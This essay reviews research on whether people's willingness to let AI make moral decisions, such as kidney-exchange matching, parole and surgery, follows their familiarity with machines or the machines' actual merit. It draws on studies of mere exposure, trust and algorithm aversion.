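# Whether Familiarity Rather Than Merit Drives Public Willingness to Delegate Moral Decisions to AI

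## What familiarity and merit mean when people hand over moral decisions

Kidney exchange is for patients who need a transplant and have a relative or friend willing to donate, but cannot safely take that person's kidney. Two such patients can sometimes swap donors. Searching a large pool for swaps is more than people can manage by hand, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and elsewhere use algorithms. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) describe how these work in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. The software starts from a list of patient-donor pairs, records which donors suit which patients, and looks for closed loops in which every patient receives a kidney from another pair's donor. Loops usually include two to four pairs at most, because surgeons carry out all the transplants in a loop at the same time so that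 no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Tsukamoto (2026), in *Strategyproof Voluntary Pairwise Exchange with Dichotomous Preferences*, notes that American programmes have moved on to three- and four-way exchanges, while two-way swaps still matter in France, Italy, Sweden and India.

A donor can give only one kidney, so two exchanges that include the same donor can't both go ahead. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy, explains that the software in the American programme has to choose a set of exchanges in which no pair appears twice. Maximising the number of transplants often leaves a tie. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair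 can swap with either of the others but not both, so two people get kidneys and one type B patient goes without. Choosing between the two type B patients by age, waiting time or lot is a moral decision, and in practice software makes it by applying weights that people gave it.

Many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, cite work reporting this dislike from between 2017 and 2022, nearly all of it published before chatbots came into common use. But Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, found that people were more favourable to computers making a decision if they had already heard of computers doing so. Perhaps people hear about the systems that work and accept them for that reason, in which case acceptance follows merit. Or they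 may come to accept whatever has been around for a while, in which case acceptance follows familiarity and even a poor system could gain it over time.

Familiarity means having heard of, seen or used machines that make a given kind of decision, with or without knowing how well they do it. Kramer and colleagues asked participants how much they had "heard about, or had experience with" computers that could perform each task, and someone could truthfully answer "a great deal" about a system with a very poor record. Merit means how good a decision-maker is at a given kind of decision. It includes the error rate, the values the decision-maker applies, and whether the people affected can get an explanation and contest the outcome. Reliability, the measurable part of merit, is how often a system decides correctly by an agreed standard.

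Delegation means letting a system make the decision, as opposed to taking its advice and deciding oneself. The distinction can blur, as in kidney exchange, where the algorithm decides which patient gets the offer but a surgeon may still turn the organ down. Willingness to delegate tracks reliability if it rises and falls with how reliable the system is. Familiarity can also affect willingness at the same time. A person might be more willing to delegate to a well-known system at first, and still become less willing when it makes mistakes.

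### Why merit is hard to measure

For some machines, merit means little more than reliability. Bonnefon and colleagues describe "implicit" moral machines, which have no moral values written into them but can do harm by making mistakes, as when a skin-cancer detector misses a tumour. Their main examples of "explicit" moral machines, which have to settle dilemmas, include kidney exchange.

Even there, some errors are factual. For example, the algorithm matches a donor with a patient, but a late test shows that they are incompatible and the transplant does not happen. In their simulations, Freedman and colleagues assumed that half of all proposed matches would fail because of incompatibility, a surgeon's refusal of the organ, or logistics. Anyone can count these failures, though not all of them are the algorithm's fault. The count also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. Bonnefon and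 colleagues recall that journalists investigated COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending, and found that it was wrong as often about white defendants as about black ones, but that its mistakes were more likely to hurt the defendant when the defendant was black.

Errors of value are harder to identify because people disagree about what counts as one. In 2016 and 2017, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online participants to choose between fictional kidney patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Participants chose the healthy young light drinker in 94% of that patient's comparisons and the old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. The researchers turned these choices into scores and had the kidney-matching algorithm use them only to break ties between solutions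 with the same number of transplants. Over five simulated years, the standard and scored versions each matched about 61.7% of pairs, but the scored version matched the best-liked patients nearly twice as often as the least-liked. The two versions are equally reliable by the number of patients matched, a standard everybody can agree on, but the choice between them could affect whether a 70-year-old who used to drink heavily gets a kidney.

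It is hard to call the scored version better because it follows public opinion, since people disagree with one another and individuals change their answers. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, notes that allocation preferences vary widely between individuals, and proposes repeatedly drawing the weights from the whole spread of preferences instead of fixing one set. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put the same six kidney choices to about 400 people in three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some of those changes may reflect second thoughts and others tiredness, and researchers can't tell which from the choices alone. So when a researcher scores a system against one person's answers and reports an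 error rate of 4% or 8%, that person's own answers may vary by that much or more.

A patient might get the right result under the right values and still have a fair complaint about the procedure. In 2013 the American programme awarded 200 points to a match with no mismatched tissue markers and 125 to a highly sensitised patient, meaning one whose antibodies rule out most donors (Stewart, Leishman and colleagues, 2013, *Tuning the OPTN's KPD Optimization Algorithm*). Each number is a value judgment. Freedman and colleagues describe such weights as often opaque and chosen ad hoc by a committee. The American board approved a revision in December 2015, but OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) gives its effective date as 24 October 2019. When the new points went into the software, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which runs the matching, told users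 that the changes were "behind-the-scenes" and invisible to them (*KPD system priority points updated*).

Experimenters can show participants little more than an error rate. If participants respond to it, they are tracking reliability, but that doesn't show that they would notice a change in the tie-breaking weights.

### Four ways familiarity could go with acceptance

Suppose people who know of a system also tend to accept it. This could happen in at least four ways, which have different implications when the system is bad.

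The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, without learning anything good about it. Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure alone is enough to improve an attitude. By "mere" he meant that a person only has to be able to perceive the thing, without any reward or recommendation. Liking typically rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so early exposures add the most.

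Repeated exposure can make people warm even to something they have reason to dislike. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, showed 96 students photographs of strangers' faces, some up to 25 times. They told half the students that the men were distinguished scholars and the other half that they were criminals. The "criminals" started with lower ratings, but their ratings also rose with repetition. The rise disappeared only among students who heard a crime named, such as arson or blackmail, every time a face appeared. Those students' overall ratings stayed roughly flat, and their ratings of the men's honesty and goodness fell. If the same holds for machines, people will grow more accepting of a bad system as they keep encountering it, unless they hear about its failures when they do. With kidney exchange they rarely would, because a patient who gets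 no offer cannot see whether the ranking was at fault. But liking a face more is very different from letting a machine decide who gets a kidney, so the analogy may not hold.

People may also infer competence from the fact of use. Someone who hears that hospitals rely on a matching program may reason that the hospitals would have dropped it if it did not work. Kramer and colleagues suggest this explanation for some of their results. The inference is reasonable where adopters check performance and drop systems that fail, but poor where they bought the system to save money or cannot see its errors. If people reason this way, they will accept a bad system in use as readily as a good one until they learn that nobody checked it. Their acceptance should then drop because it rested on a false belief, whereas liking from mere exposure does not depend on such a belief. Not everyone infers quality from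 use. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* reports two studies in which people who resist change tended to favour common or long-standing things, while people who accept change rated the same things lower.

A more reassuring possibility is that people familiar with a system have learned its true record by using it or reading about its results, and their opinion reflects what they found. In that case, familiarity affects opinion by informing people about merit, and a bad system should lose support as people get to know it. This only works if outcomes are visible. A failed match shows up quickly, but a tie-break that favours the wrong patient never shows up as an error, so people will probably learn about a system's reliability long before they learn about the values behind its decisions.

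Approval may also cause familiarity, if people who already approve of a technology seek it out, read about it and use it. Zajonc's early evidence raised the same worry. He took 154 pairs of opposites, such as "happiness" and "unhappiness", and found that in 126 of them the word people preferred was also more common in print. Frequent use might make a word pleasant, or people might talk more about pleasant things, and he could not tell which from the counts. He therefore ran experiments that controlled how often people saw a word. If approval comes first, the people familiar with a bad system will be those who approved of it from the start, and making others familiar with it will not change their opinion.

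Bad systems that people know well are the most useful test, because only the account in which people learn a system's record predicts that acceptance will fall as familiarity grows. Acceptance of a good, familiar system is consistent with all four accounts, so it provides very little evidence for choosing between them.

### Trust, and what people do with it

Psychologists mostly discuss these matters in terms of trust, which can mean several things. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish four of them in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Actual trustworthiness consists of the features that make a system worthy of trust, which is close to what merit means here. Perceived trustworthiness is people's impression of those features. Trust as an attitude is willingness to rely on the system when the outcome is uncertain, and trusting behaviour is actually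 relying on it, for instance by delegating. In the standard model, perceived trustworthiness produces the attitude, which produces the behaviour.

Trust in a system and use of it do not always go together. Everett and colleagues point to studies in which people say they trust a system but then do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgments about equally on the advice of either. They warn policymakers that use is not evidence of public trust or acceptance.

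Familiarity could be linked to people's attitudes toward an AI system in several ways. Learning the system's record, or inferring its competence from use, changes how trustworthy people think it is. Mere exposure could improve their attitude directly, without changing their beliefs about its accuracy. In reverse causation, the attitude comes before the exposure. Researchers can begin to distinguish these explanations by asking separately how accurate people think a system is and whether they would let it decide. Some widely used questionnaires make this difficult because they combine "the system is reliable" and "the system has integrity" in one undivided scale. Much of the research that Everett and colleagues review also measures people's attitudes only once, and the systems studied a decade ago had little in common with the language models people now talk to every day.

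Everett and colleagues call trust calibrated when it is appropriate to the system's actual trustworthiness. Tracking reliability is a weaker requirement. Someone who holds machines to far too high a standard may trust two systems too little, but their trust still tracks reliability if they prefer the more reliable one.

### What misplaced familiarity can cost

In an invented example, two fields each involve 10,000 decisions, and humans working alone err in 6% of them. System A, which everyone has heard of, works in one field and errs in 8% of cases. System B, which hardly anyone knows, works in the other and errs in 4%. If people hand 70% of the cases in the first field to A, A gets 560 wrong and humans get 180 of the remaining 3,000 wrong. If they hand 40% of the cases in the second field to B, B gets 160 wrong and humans get 360 of the remaining 6,000 wrong.

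| Share of cases delegated | Errors in A's field | Errors in B's field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 70% to A, 40% to B | 740 | 520 | 1,260 |
| 40% to A, 70% to B | 680 | 460 | 1,140 |
| None to A, all to B | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Moving 100 cases from humans to A adds two errors on average, and moving 100 to B removes two. The total number of errors is therefore 1,200 + 200 × (A's share − B's share), so delegation increases total errors whenever A gets the larger share. Delegation that follows familiarity would give A the larger share and leave people worse off than if they had never delegated. If the familiar system had been the better one, the same habit would have prevented 60 errors, so people who go by familiarity can look like good judges when they are only lucky.

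The calculations weight all errors equally, however serious, and are based on people delegating cases at random. Someone who keeps the cases a system handles badly, instead of delegating them, would do better. The calculations also exclude any human check on the systems' output. A check would help only to the extent that the checker avoids automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output without enough scrutiny.

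To choose well in this example, people need to know the error rates of both humans and machines, but their estimates of the human rate are unreliable. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a representative German sample who estimated that human experts err 20–30% of the time when predicting loan defaults or reoffending, which is probably too low. The same respondents wanted machines to err less than 10% of the time.

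## Experiments that ask people to choose between a human and a machine

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked online participants in the United States and Canada how acceptable it was for machines to make decisions about life, death and liberty. In most of their nine studies, each participant read about one decision-maker, either human or machine, and said whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray reversed the last answer and averaged the three to get a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

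In the driving scenario, participants read about a new car model in which either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions. In the parole scenario, either a state committee or CompNet, a government supercomputer, makes the decision. In the medical scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either Dr. Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military scenario, either Colonel Jones or CompNet fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. The participant numbers below include the few people whom Bigman and Gray later dropped for failing comprehension questions.

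| Decision | Outcome described | Participants | Score for human | Score for machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | None | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery | Child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike | Four children die | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike, no mention of compassion | Four children die | 243 | 2.77 | 1.65 |
| Missile strike | Failure for some participants, success for others | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 |
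| Surgery | Child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The machine scored below 3, the midpoint of the scale, every time. Each person rated only one decision-maker, so these studies do not show what percentage of people preferred the human.

Participants may have rated the machine lower because they expected it to decide badly, so Bigman and Gray began to describe outcomes. In the study with 485 people, a successful strike raised the average score for the officer and computer together from 2.37 to 3.08. Participants still preferred the officer, and the gap between the two did not change by a statistically significant amount. But one good result is weak evidence of merit. The operation had only a 5% chance of killing the child, so someone who learns that he survived learns very little about how well HealthComp chooses.

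Some of the early descriptions also favoured the human, presenting the doctor and the colonel as highly capable of compassion and the computers as "totally lacking" in it. Bigman and Gray left out the wording about compassion when they repeated the missile study and when they wrote the version in which the child recovers, and the human still scored higher both times.

### Why people want a human

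Bigman and Gray argue that people prefer a human because they think a moral decision-maker needs a mind and that machines have too little of one. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the parole committee 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and CompNet 2.73 and 1.20. When Bigman and Gray adjusted for these ratings, the gap in permissibility between the committee and CompNet shrank from about 1.6 points to about 0.6. In the surgery studies and the first missile study, the same adjustment left no significant gap.

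Such an adjustment cannot establish what causes what. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its intelligence lower for that reason. A better test is to change how much mind the decision-maker seems to have, and Bigman and Gray did this twice. In one study, 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke flatly and called itself devoid of emotion or spoke expressively and said it had feelings. The expressive version raised ratings of its experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unsettles people, which cancelled out any benefit. Another possibility is that few participants believed the recording, since 1.95 is still close to the bottom of the scale.

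The other test varied the description of a human, Colonel Jones, who ordered a risky missile strike. Among the 485 people who read about him, his permissibility score rose from 2.71 to 3.27 when he was described as a capable thinker instead of a poor one, and from 2.76 to 3.24 when he was described as more able to feel. Perceived mind therefore affects who people think should decide, but each effect is only about a third of the gap between the colonel and the computer in the comparable missile study.

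People object much less when the machine only gives advice. Bigman and Gray offered 100 participants three ways of deciding about the child's operation: 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. In total, 68 wanted the machine involved, but 96 wanted the doctor to decide. The study was small, and Bigman and Gray advise caution, but it suggests that people who welcome a machine's advice on a moral decision may still refuse to let the machine make it.

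### Experiments in which people pick the algorithm

The preference for humans is weaker in other settings, and sometimes it reverses. In *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), a majority chose an algorithm to make a fairness decision that affected their own pay. Participants earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). Chugunova and Luhan then paired them and asked each person whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, a random draw determined whose choice counted. The 192 people asked this question each answered it six times, with different partners, and picked the algorithm about 64% of the time. In economic games that Gogoll and Uhl had run a few years earlier, people preferred to delegate to humans.

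Chugunova and Luhan expected people to choose the algorithm to avoid bias. Participants first chose between two paintings. Even such a trivial difference in taste can lead people to favour those who share theirs. When the human decision-maker was told which painting each person had picked, participants chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% when the decision-maker was not told. Even those who shared the human's taste, and so could hope for favourable treatment, chose the algorithm 63.4% of the time.

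The way the experiment described the two options may explain more. Participants knew that the algorithm followed the judgments of several hundred people surveyed about fair distributions, whereas the human was a single stranger told to be fair. Some may have preferred several hundred opinions to one. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, which Chugunova and Luhan take as a sign that they were not simply avoiding an unpredictable individual. But someone can want a broader range of opinion without being especially cautious.

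Participants made all their choices before they saw any results. Afterwards, they were slightly more satisfied with the human decisions, even after Chugunova and Luhan allowed for who had gained and who had lost. Because the algorithm dealt with luck, effort and talent separately, 13% of its decisions followed no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the human ones. Nobody could have known this in advance, and participants rated such decisions much lower. Most of the choices therefore went to the algorithm, although it did worse by a standard the participants turned out to care about. The results predate widespread use of chatbots, since the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022) summarised them before ChatGPT appeared that November. Nearly all the participants were students, and they earned less than €9 on average, so the stakes were far lower than in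 deciding whether a child has surgery.

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2021) collected 3,971 responses from Americans about decisions closer to everyday life: who wins a coffee shop's gift card, who gets a bank loan, whether a driver has to pay a traffic fine, and who joins a clinical trial of a promising treatment. They randomly assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm to make the decision, then described the cost, speed and error rate of both and let the respondent switch.

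Overall, 52% chose the algorithm, from 44% for the traffic fine to 58% for the loan. Much of this majority is due to the design, because the algorithm was cheaper or paid out more in about half the cases and was faster in about half, while the human never had either advantage. When cost and speed were equal and the error rates were unknown, 65% chose the human. This preference matches the direction of Bigman and Gray's finding, but it was easily reversed. When the algorithm was faster or cheaper and its error rate was still unknown, 65% chose the algorithm.

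Bambauer and Risch also saw how some people reacted when an algorithm ruled against them. Their software rejected respondents who failed an attention check, which denied them payment, and more than twenty of them wrote to ask a human to overrule it. People who have lost money will naturally appeal. Still, the chance to contest a decision is part of merit, and the survey's descriptions left it out, covering only cost, speed, error rates and access to personal information.

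In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025), participants saw a human expert and an algorithm side by side, with the same kinds of information about each. They rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75 in a hypothetical investing experiment with 211 people, and 4.09 in a second experiment where 210 people each had a real pound to invest. Neither average differs significantly from the midpoint of 4. Participants based their preference mostly on the expected profit, which was either 3% or 21%.

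A third experiment asked 210 people whether a human or an algorithm should pick a date for them. Lower scores favoured the human, and the average of 3.5 leaned slightly that way. Schaap and colleagues found that control, meaning the final say over the match, mattered more than accuracy. Participants without the final say were delegating the decision rather than taking advice. The average preference was 2.22, strongly towards the human, when only the human expert left participants the final say, and 5.55 when only the algorithm did. People disliked giving up the decision to either one, so some of what looks like aversion to machines may be reluctance to delegate at all. None of the three experiments involved a moral decision.

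Algorithm appreciation also concerns advice. It means giving more weight to the same advice when it supposedly comes from an algorithm. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, a widely cited 2019 paper by Logg and colleagues found that people preferred advice from AI to advice from humans. Schaap and colleagues point out that this holds when people do not see the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues had found in 2015 that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. People can like a computer's advice and still refuse to let it decide, as the 64 people who wanted HealthComp to advise Dr. Jones show.

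### Applying rules and making them

Moral work also includes applying rules set by someone else. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this moral compliance and argue that people find AI better suited to it than to moral decision-making. They asked 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour in its supply chain, although looser standards would make it more money. Participants read either that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them consistently, or that it had no standards yet and needed someone to define them. They then rated whether a human called Everett or an AI called Evalu8 would bring about more ethical outcomes in the role, using a slider from 0 (fully favouring the human) to 100 (fully favouring the AI).

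The average was 46.9 for applying the rules and 34.5 for making them. People were more open to AI when the rules already existed, but both averages are on the human side of 50. Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 34 points in each group. The question was which of the two would produce more ethical outcomes, and someone could expect better outcomes from the AI and still object to giving it the job.

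When participants explained their answers, 35% of those who read about applying rules mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% of those who read about making rules. In the rule-making group, 52% said that moral matters need a human because they involve emotion, judgment or complexity, compared with 33% in the rule-applying group.

In four earlier experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people were more willing to buy from a company if an AI checked its ethical compliance than if a human did. For athletic shoes, the average intention to buy was 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the human, on a seven-point scale. However, the human was an executive at a company where looser standards could mean higher profits, which gave people some reason to distrust the human. When the researchers dropped the word "executive" and compared the AI, Evalu8, directly with the human, Everett,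 the average preference no longer favoured AI.

Kidney exchange involves both kinds of work, since a committee sets the points and software applies them. If the clothing results carry over, people should mind the software less when they know that humans set the points.

### Results from hundreds of comparisons

Two meta-analyses from 2025 pool experiments of this kind across many subjects. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela combined 440 results from 76,142 people, over two decades of research, and found a mild aversion to AI on average, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. At this size, a randomly chosen person who rates the human will give a higher score than a randomly chosen person who rates the machine about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

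Bigman and Gray's comparisons between human and machine give values from 0.62 to 1.61, roughly three to eight times the general average. People therefore resist machines unusually strongly in life-and-death moral decisions, and the general average would badly understate that resistance. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance depends heavily on the context, is changing quickly, and often results from the way researchers study it. Bigman and Gray's figures date from 2018, so they are a poor guide to the current gap.

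Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 results from 163 studies and found that people favour AI (d = 0.27) when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not call for attention to what is unique about the individual. If either condition is missing, they tend to prefer humans. The paper's supplement lists other factors that might matter, including whether the AI is a physical robot or only software, whether the researchers measured behaviour or attitudes, and whether each participant judged both options or just one.

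The first condition concerns how capable people think the AI is, whether they learned that from its record or inferred it from its use, so it does not establish that acceptance follows merit. The second condition helps explain the resistance in medicine and parole, where people may want someone to look closely at the individual case.

### When people know the success rates

Bigman and Gray's final study comes closest to testing whether merit matters in a moral decision. They asked 201 people to choose either Dr. Jones or HealthComp to decide on the child's operation, this time giving the success rate of each. When both had a rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. Raising HealthComp's rate to 95% while keeping the doctor's at 75% increased that share to 72%. The other 28% chose the doctor, even though the doctor's decisions turned out badly five times as often.

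The effect disappeared when people saw only one decision-maker. In the other half of the study, 482 people rated either Dr. Jones or HealthComp, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. All of them had read that doctors average 75%. The higher rate made no detectable difference to permissibility ratings for either the doctor or the machine. People surely care whether a doctor makes good decisions, so a success rate probably has little effect unless a rival's rate is shown next to it. Outside experiments, people usually hear about a machine decision-maker on its own, so they may not respond to its reliability even though they would care about it in a direct comparison.

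Bambauer and Risch's respondents also chose between a human and an algorithm. When one had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% chose the more accurate option. But better financial terms made more people willing to accept a less accurate algorithm. When the algorithm had the high error rate and the human the low one, 17% chose the algorithm if costs and benefits were equal, and 34% did if it offered better terms.

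The random starting assignment had a large effect too, although it carried no information about quality. When price and speed were equal, 48% of those who started with the algorithm kept it, while 28% of those who started with the human switched to the algorithm. Across the whole survey, starting with the algorithm raised the odds of choosing it slightly more than learning that humans had a high error rate did. Having an algorithm as the default is different from being familiar with it, but the result shows that people can favour a decision-maker for reasons unrelated to merit even when they have information about merit.

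A track record can also concern values. In one of their shoe-company experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues told some of their 601 participants that the compliance checker, whether AI or human, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. Intention to buy fell by almost the same amount in both cases, from 4.85 to 3.49 when the checker was an AI and from 4.53 to 3.19 when it was a human. However, willingness to buy shoes is only indirect evidence about willingness to delegate.

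In all these cases the experimenters described the machine's record in a sentence or two, and participants had little reason to doubt it. Most of the other experiments gave no record. A low score for CompNet could therefore reflect a principled objection to machines deciding about parole, a guess that this one would decide badly, or the strangeness of the idea in 2018. Bigman and Gray raised the last possibility when they suggested that people in Japan might be more used to robots and so more willing to accept robots' moral decisions. They did not test this, and none of these experiments varied how familiar the machine was.

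## Experiments that make a machine decision-maker more familiar

Kramer and colleagues varied familiarity in 2018, although their main aim was to find out what kind of person prefers a computer to a human as a decision-maker. In three surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, they asked 98, 98 and 100 people about 18 situations in which AI already made decisions or might soon do so. One situation involved a country that is writing its constitution after a revolution and has to settle how to sentence the guilty. Participants used a seven-point scale from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans" to say who should make such decisions and who would be most likely to make the best ones.

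Participants filled in questionnaires on political conservatism, disgust, empathy, impulsiveness, appetite for risk and other traits, but none consistently predicted their preferences. People who cared more about being moral leaned towards computers in the first survey but not in the second. Age made no difference either.

Whether humans could override the computer also didn't matter, even after the researchers added reminders about it. This is surprising because Schaap and colleagues found that people choosing a matchmaker cared a great deal about having the final say. But Kramer's participants read about an override that someone else would control, and each read about only one arrangement. Bigman and Gray's success rates also stopped mattering when people had nothing to compare them with.

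People who thought computers were good at complicated tasks in general tended to prefer them as decision-makers. After the first survey, Kramer and colleagues noticed that participants favoured computers for jobs they might already have heard of computers doing, such as keeping a car at a safe distance from the one in front or choosing which advertisements people see, so they added a question about familiarity. In the second survey, people more familiar with computers making a given decision were significantly more likely to prefer computers for it in 16 of the 18 situations. In the third survey, this held in only 7.

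The number of significant correlations could have dropped to seven even if the underlying link stayed the same, because with about 100 people, a modest correlation of 0.2 reaches statistical significance only about half the time. Seven is also well above the one false positive that chance would typically produce in 18 tests. A later survey on 100 uses of AI, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), found median correlations between experience and acceptance of 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the type of use.

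These correlations fit all four explanations of why familiarity and acceptance go together. Kramer and colleagues also did not report separate results for their two questions, one of which asked who would make the best decisions. The correlations may therefore partly reflect a link between familiarity and belief in the computer's merit.

### Four versions of an article about kidney exchange

Kramer and colleagues tested whether familiarity causes the preference by having people read about kidney exchange. Participants in the surveys had known very little about who ran these exchanges and had preferred neither people nor computers as decision-makers. Computers already ran the exchanges, so the researchers could truthfully tell readers this.

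They ran the same experiment twice, with 88 and then 89 people. Participants gave their preferences on kidney exchange and five other situations, this time on a five-point scale. They then read an article and answered the same questions again. Every version of the article explained kidney exchange, with a diagram of three patient-donor pairs, and mentioned that either computers or humans could direct it. One version added nothing else, one added that some exchanges already used computers, one added that computers were believed to have higher success rates than humans, and one added both statements. The researchers expected the basic article to shift preferences a little, either addition to shift them more, and both together to shift them most.

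Across all the versions, preferences on kidney exchange moved 0.49 points towards computers. But in the first experiment only the bare article and the longest one produced statistically significant shifts, and in the second only the longest one did. When the researchers combined the two experiments, the shift from the "already in use" article was also significant (p = 0.022) and the shift from the "more successful" article was just short of significance (p = 0.062), though the bare article still seemed to do better than either.

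Kramer and colleagues suspected that people who got one piece of evidence noticed that another was missing. Someone who reads that computers are in use might wonder why the article doesn't mention how well they work, but an article with neither piece of evidence wouldn't prompt that question.

Chance is a simpler explanation. Only about 22 people read each version in each experiment. The paper tests whether each article's effect differs from zero, not whether the articles' effects differ from one another. One effect can be significant and another not, even when the two are nearly the same size. In the first experiment, the p-value was 0.013 for the bare article and 0.196 for the "more successful" article. If answers varied about equally in the two groups, a difference that large between their effects would arise by chance about a third of the time.

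A bigger problem is that every participant read an article about kidney exchange. There was no comparison group that read nothing or read about something unrelated, so nobody can say how much of the 0.49-point change came from the reading. Participants who answer the same question before and after reading about computers can also guess what the researcher hopes to see. Preferences about who should investigate possible bribery moved by about 0.2 points too, although the article had nothing to do with bribery and the researchers had predicted no change outside medicine. That could mean some of the change came from asking twice. But three of the five other situations showed no significant change, so participants weren't moving every answer towards computers.

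Kramer and colleagues remark that the bare article's effect looks like mere exposure, since the article offered no evidence in the computer's favour. But the article also taught people what kidney exchange is. Someone who sees a diagram of interlocking pairs for the first time may well conclude that finding such loops is a job for a computer. That is a judgment about merit, based on the nature of the task and made without knowing anything about the system's record. Also, the mere-exposure effect Zajonc described builds up over repeated encounters, and these participants had only one.

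### In use, but with no record

The third experiment is more informative because it varied what people could assume about the computer's performance. All 154 participants read the bare article. They then imagined hearing from a trusted authority that computers already coordinated kidney exchanges, that computers had higher success rates than humans, or both. For half of them, the authority also said what was missing. When it reported that computers were in use, for instance, it added that there was not yet enough data to show whether they did better than humans.

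People who heard only that computers were in use moved 0.78 points towards computers, while those who also heard that success data were lacking moved 0.29 points towards humans. The added sentence about missing evidence made a difference of more than a point.

People favoured computers more when they heard that computers did better, and adding that information about current use was lacking had no detectable effect on this shift. By contrast, a report that computers were in use persuaded people only when they could assume that the computers worked.

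Kramer and colleagues suggest that people may infer competence from use. Exposure would then raise acceptance mostly by raising people's opinion of how well the machine performs. They also suggest that participants may not have considered success rates until the sentence about missing data made them doubt the computers, just as telling someone there is no poison in the wine may put them off it by making them think of poison. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but on either one, people care about the machine's record once it comes to mind.

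Mere exposure may still play a part. The participants were imagining what they would think, and they answered several of these questions in a row, which encourages comparison. Real familiarity comes from years of news stories and encounters, and a paragraph read on a screen may be a poor substitute. Negative information can also hide the effect of exposure. When Zajonc and colleagues named a crime every time a face appeared, the usual rise in liking vanished.

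Kramer and colleagues write that more visible use of computers "might in itself generate acceptance". Their third experiment suggests that whether it does depends on how well people believe the computers perform.

### Treating existing practice as good

Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current state of affairs even when a change would be expected to turn out better, appears in many areas that have nothing to do with machines. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (2014) describes an experiment in which Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked people to choose between investments. Participants picked an option more often when it was labelled as the status quo than when it had no label. The 2014 paper suggests that some of the public's dislike of drugs that improve thinking is a dislike of novelty, and gives coffee, which some countries once banned, as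 a precedent.

Existence bias means taking something's existence as a sign that it is good. The related longevity bias means thinking better of something the longer it has been around. Neither is universal. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* reports a reanalysis of earlier American data in which the people who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican, a group the researchers expected to be more resistant to change. If the same is true of algorithms, telling people that hospitals have used one for years will reassure some of them much more than others.

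The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test for detecting status quo bias. In the test, people who think a change would be bad consider whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. Those who reject both should be able to explain why things are best as they are. To apply the test to machine decision-makers, researchers could ask people who object to replacing a committee with an algorithm whether they would replace an established algorithm with a committee.

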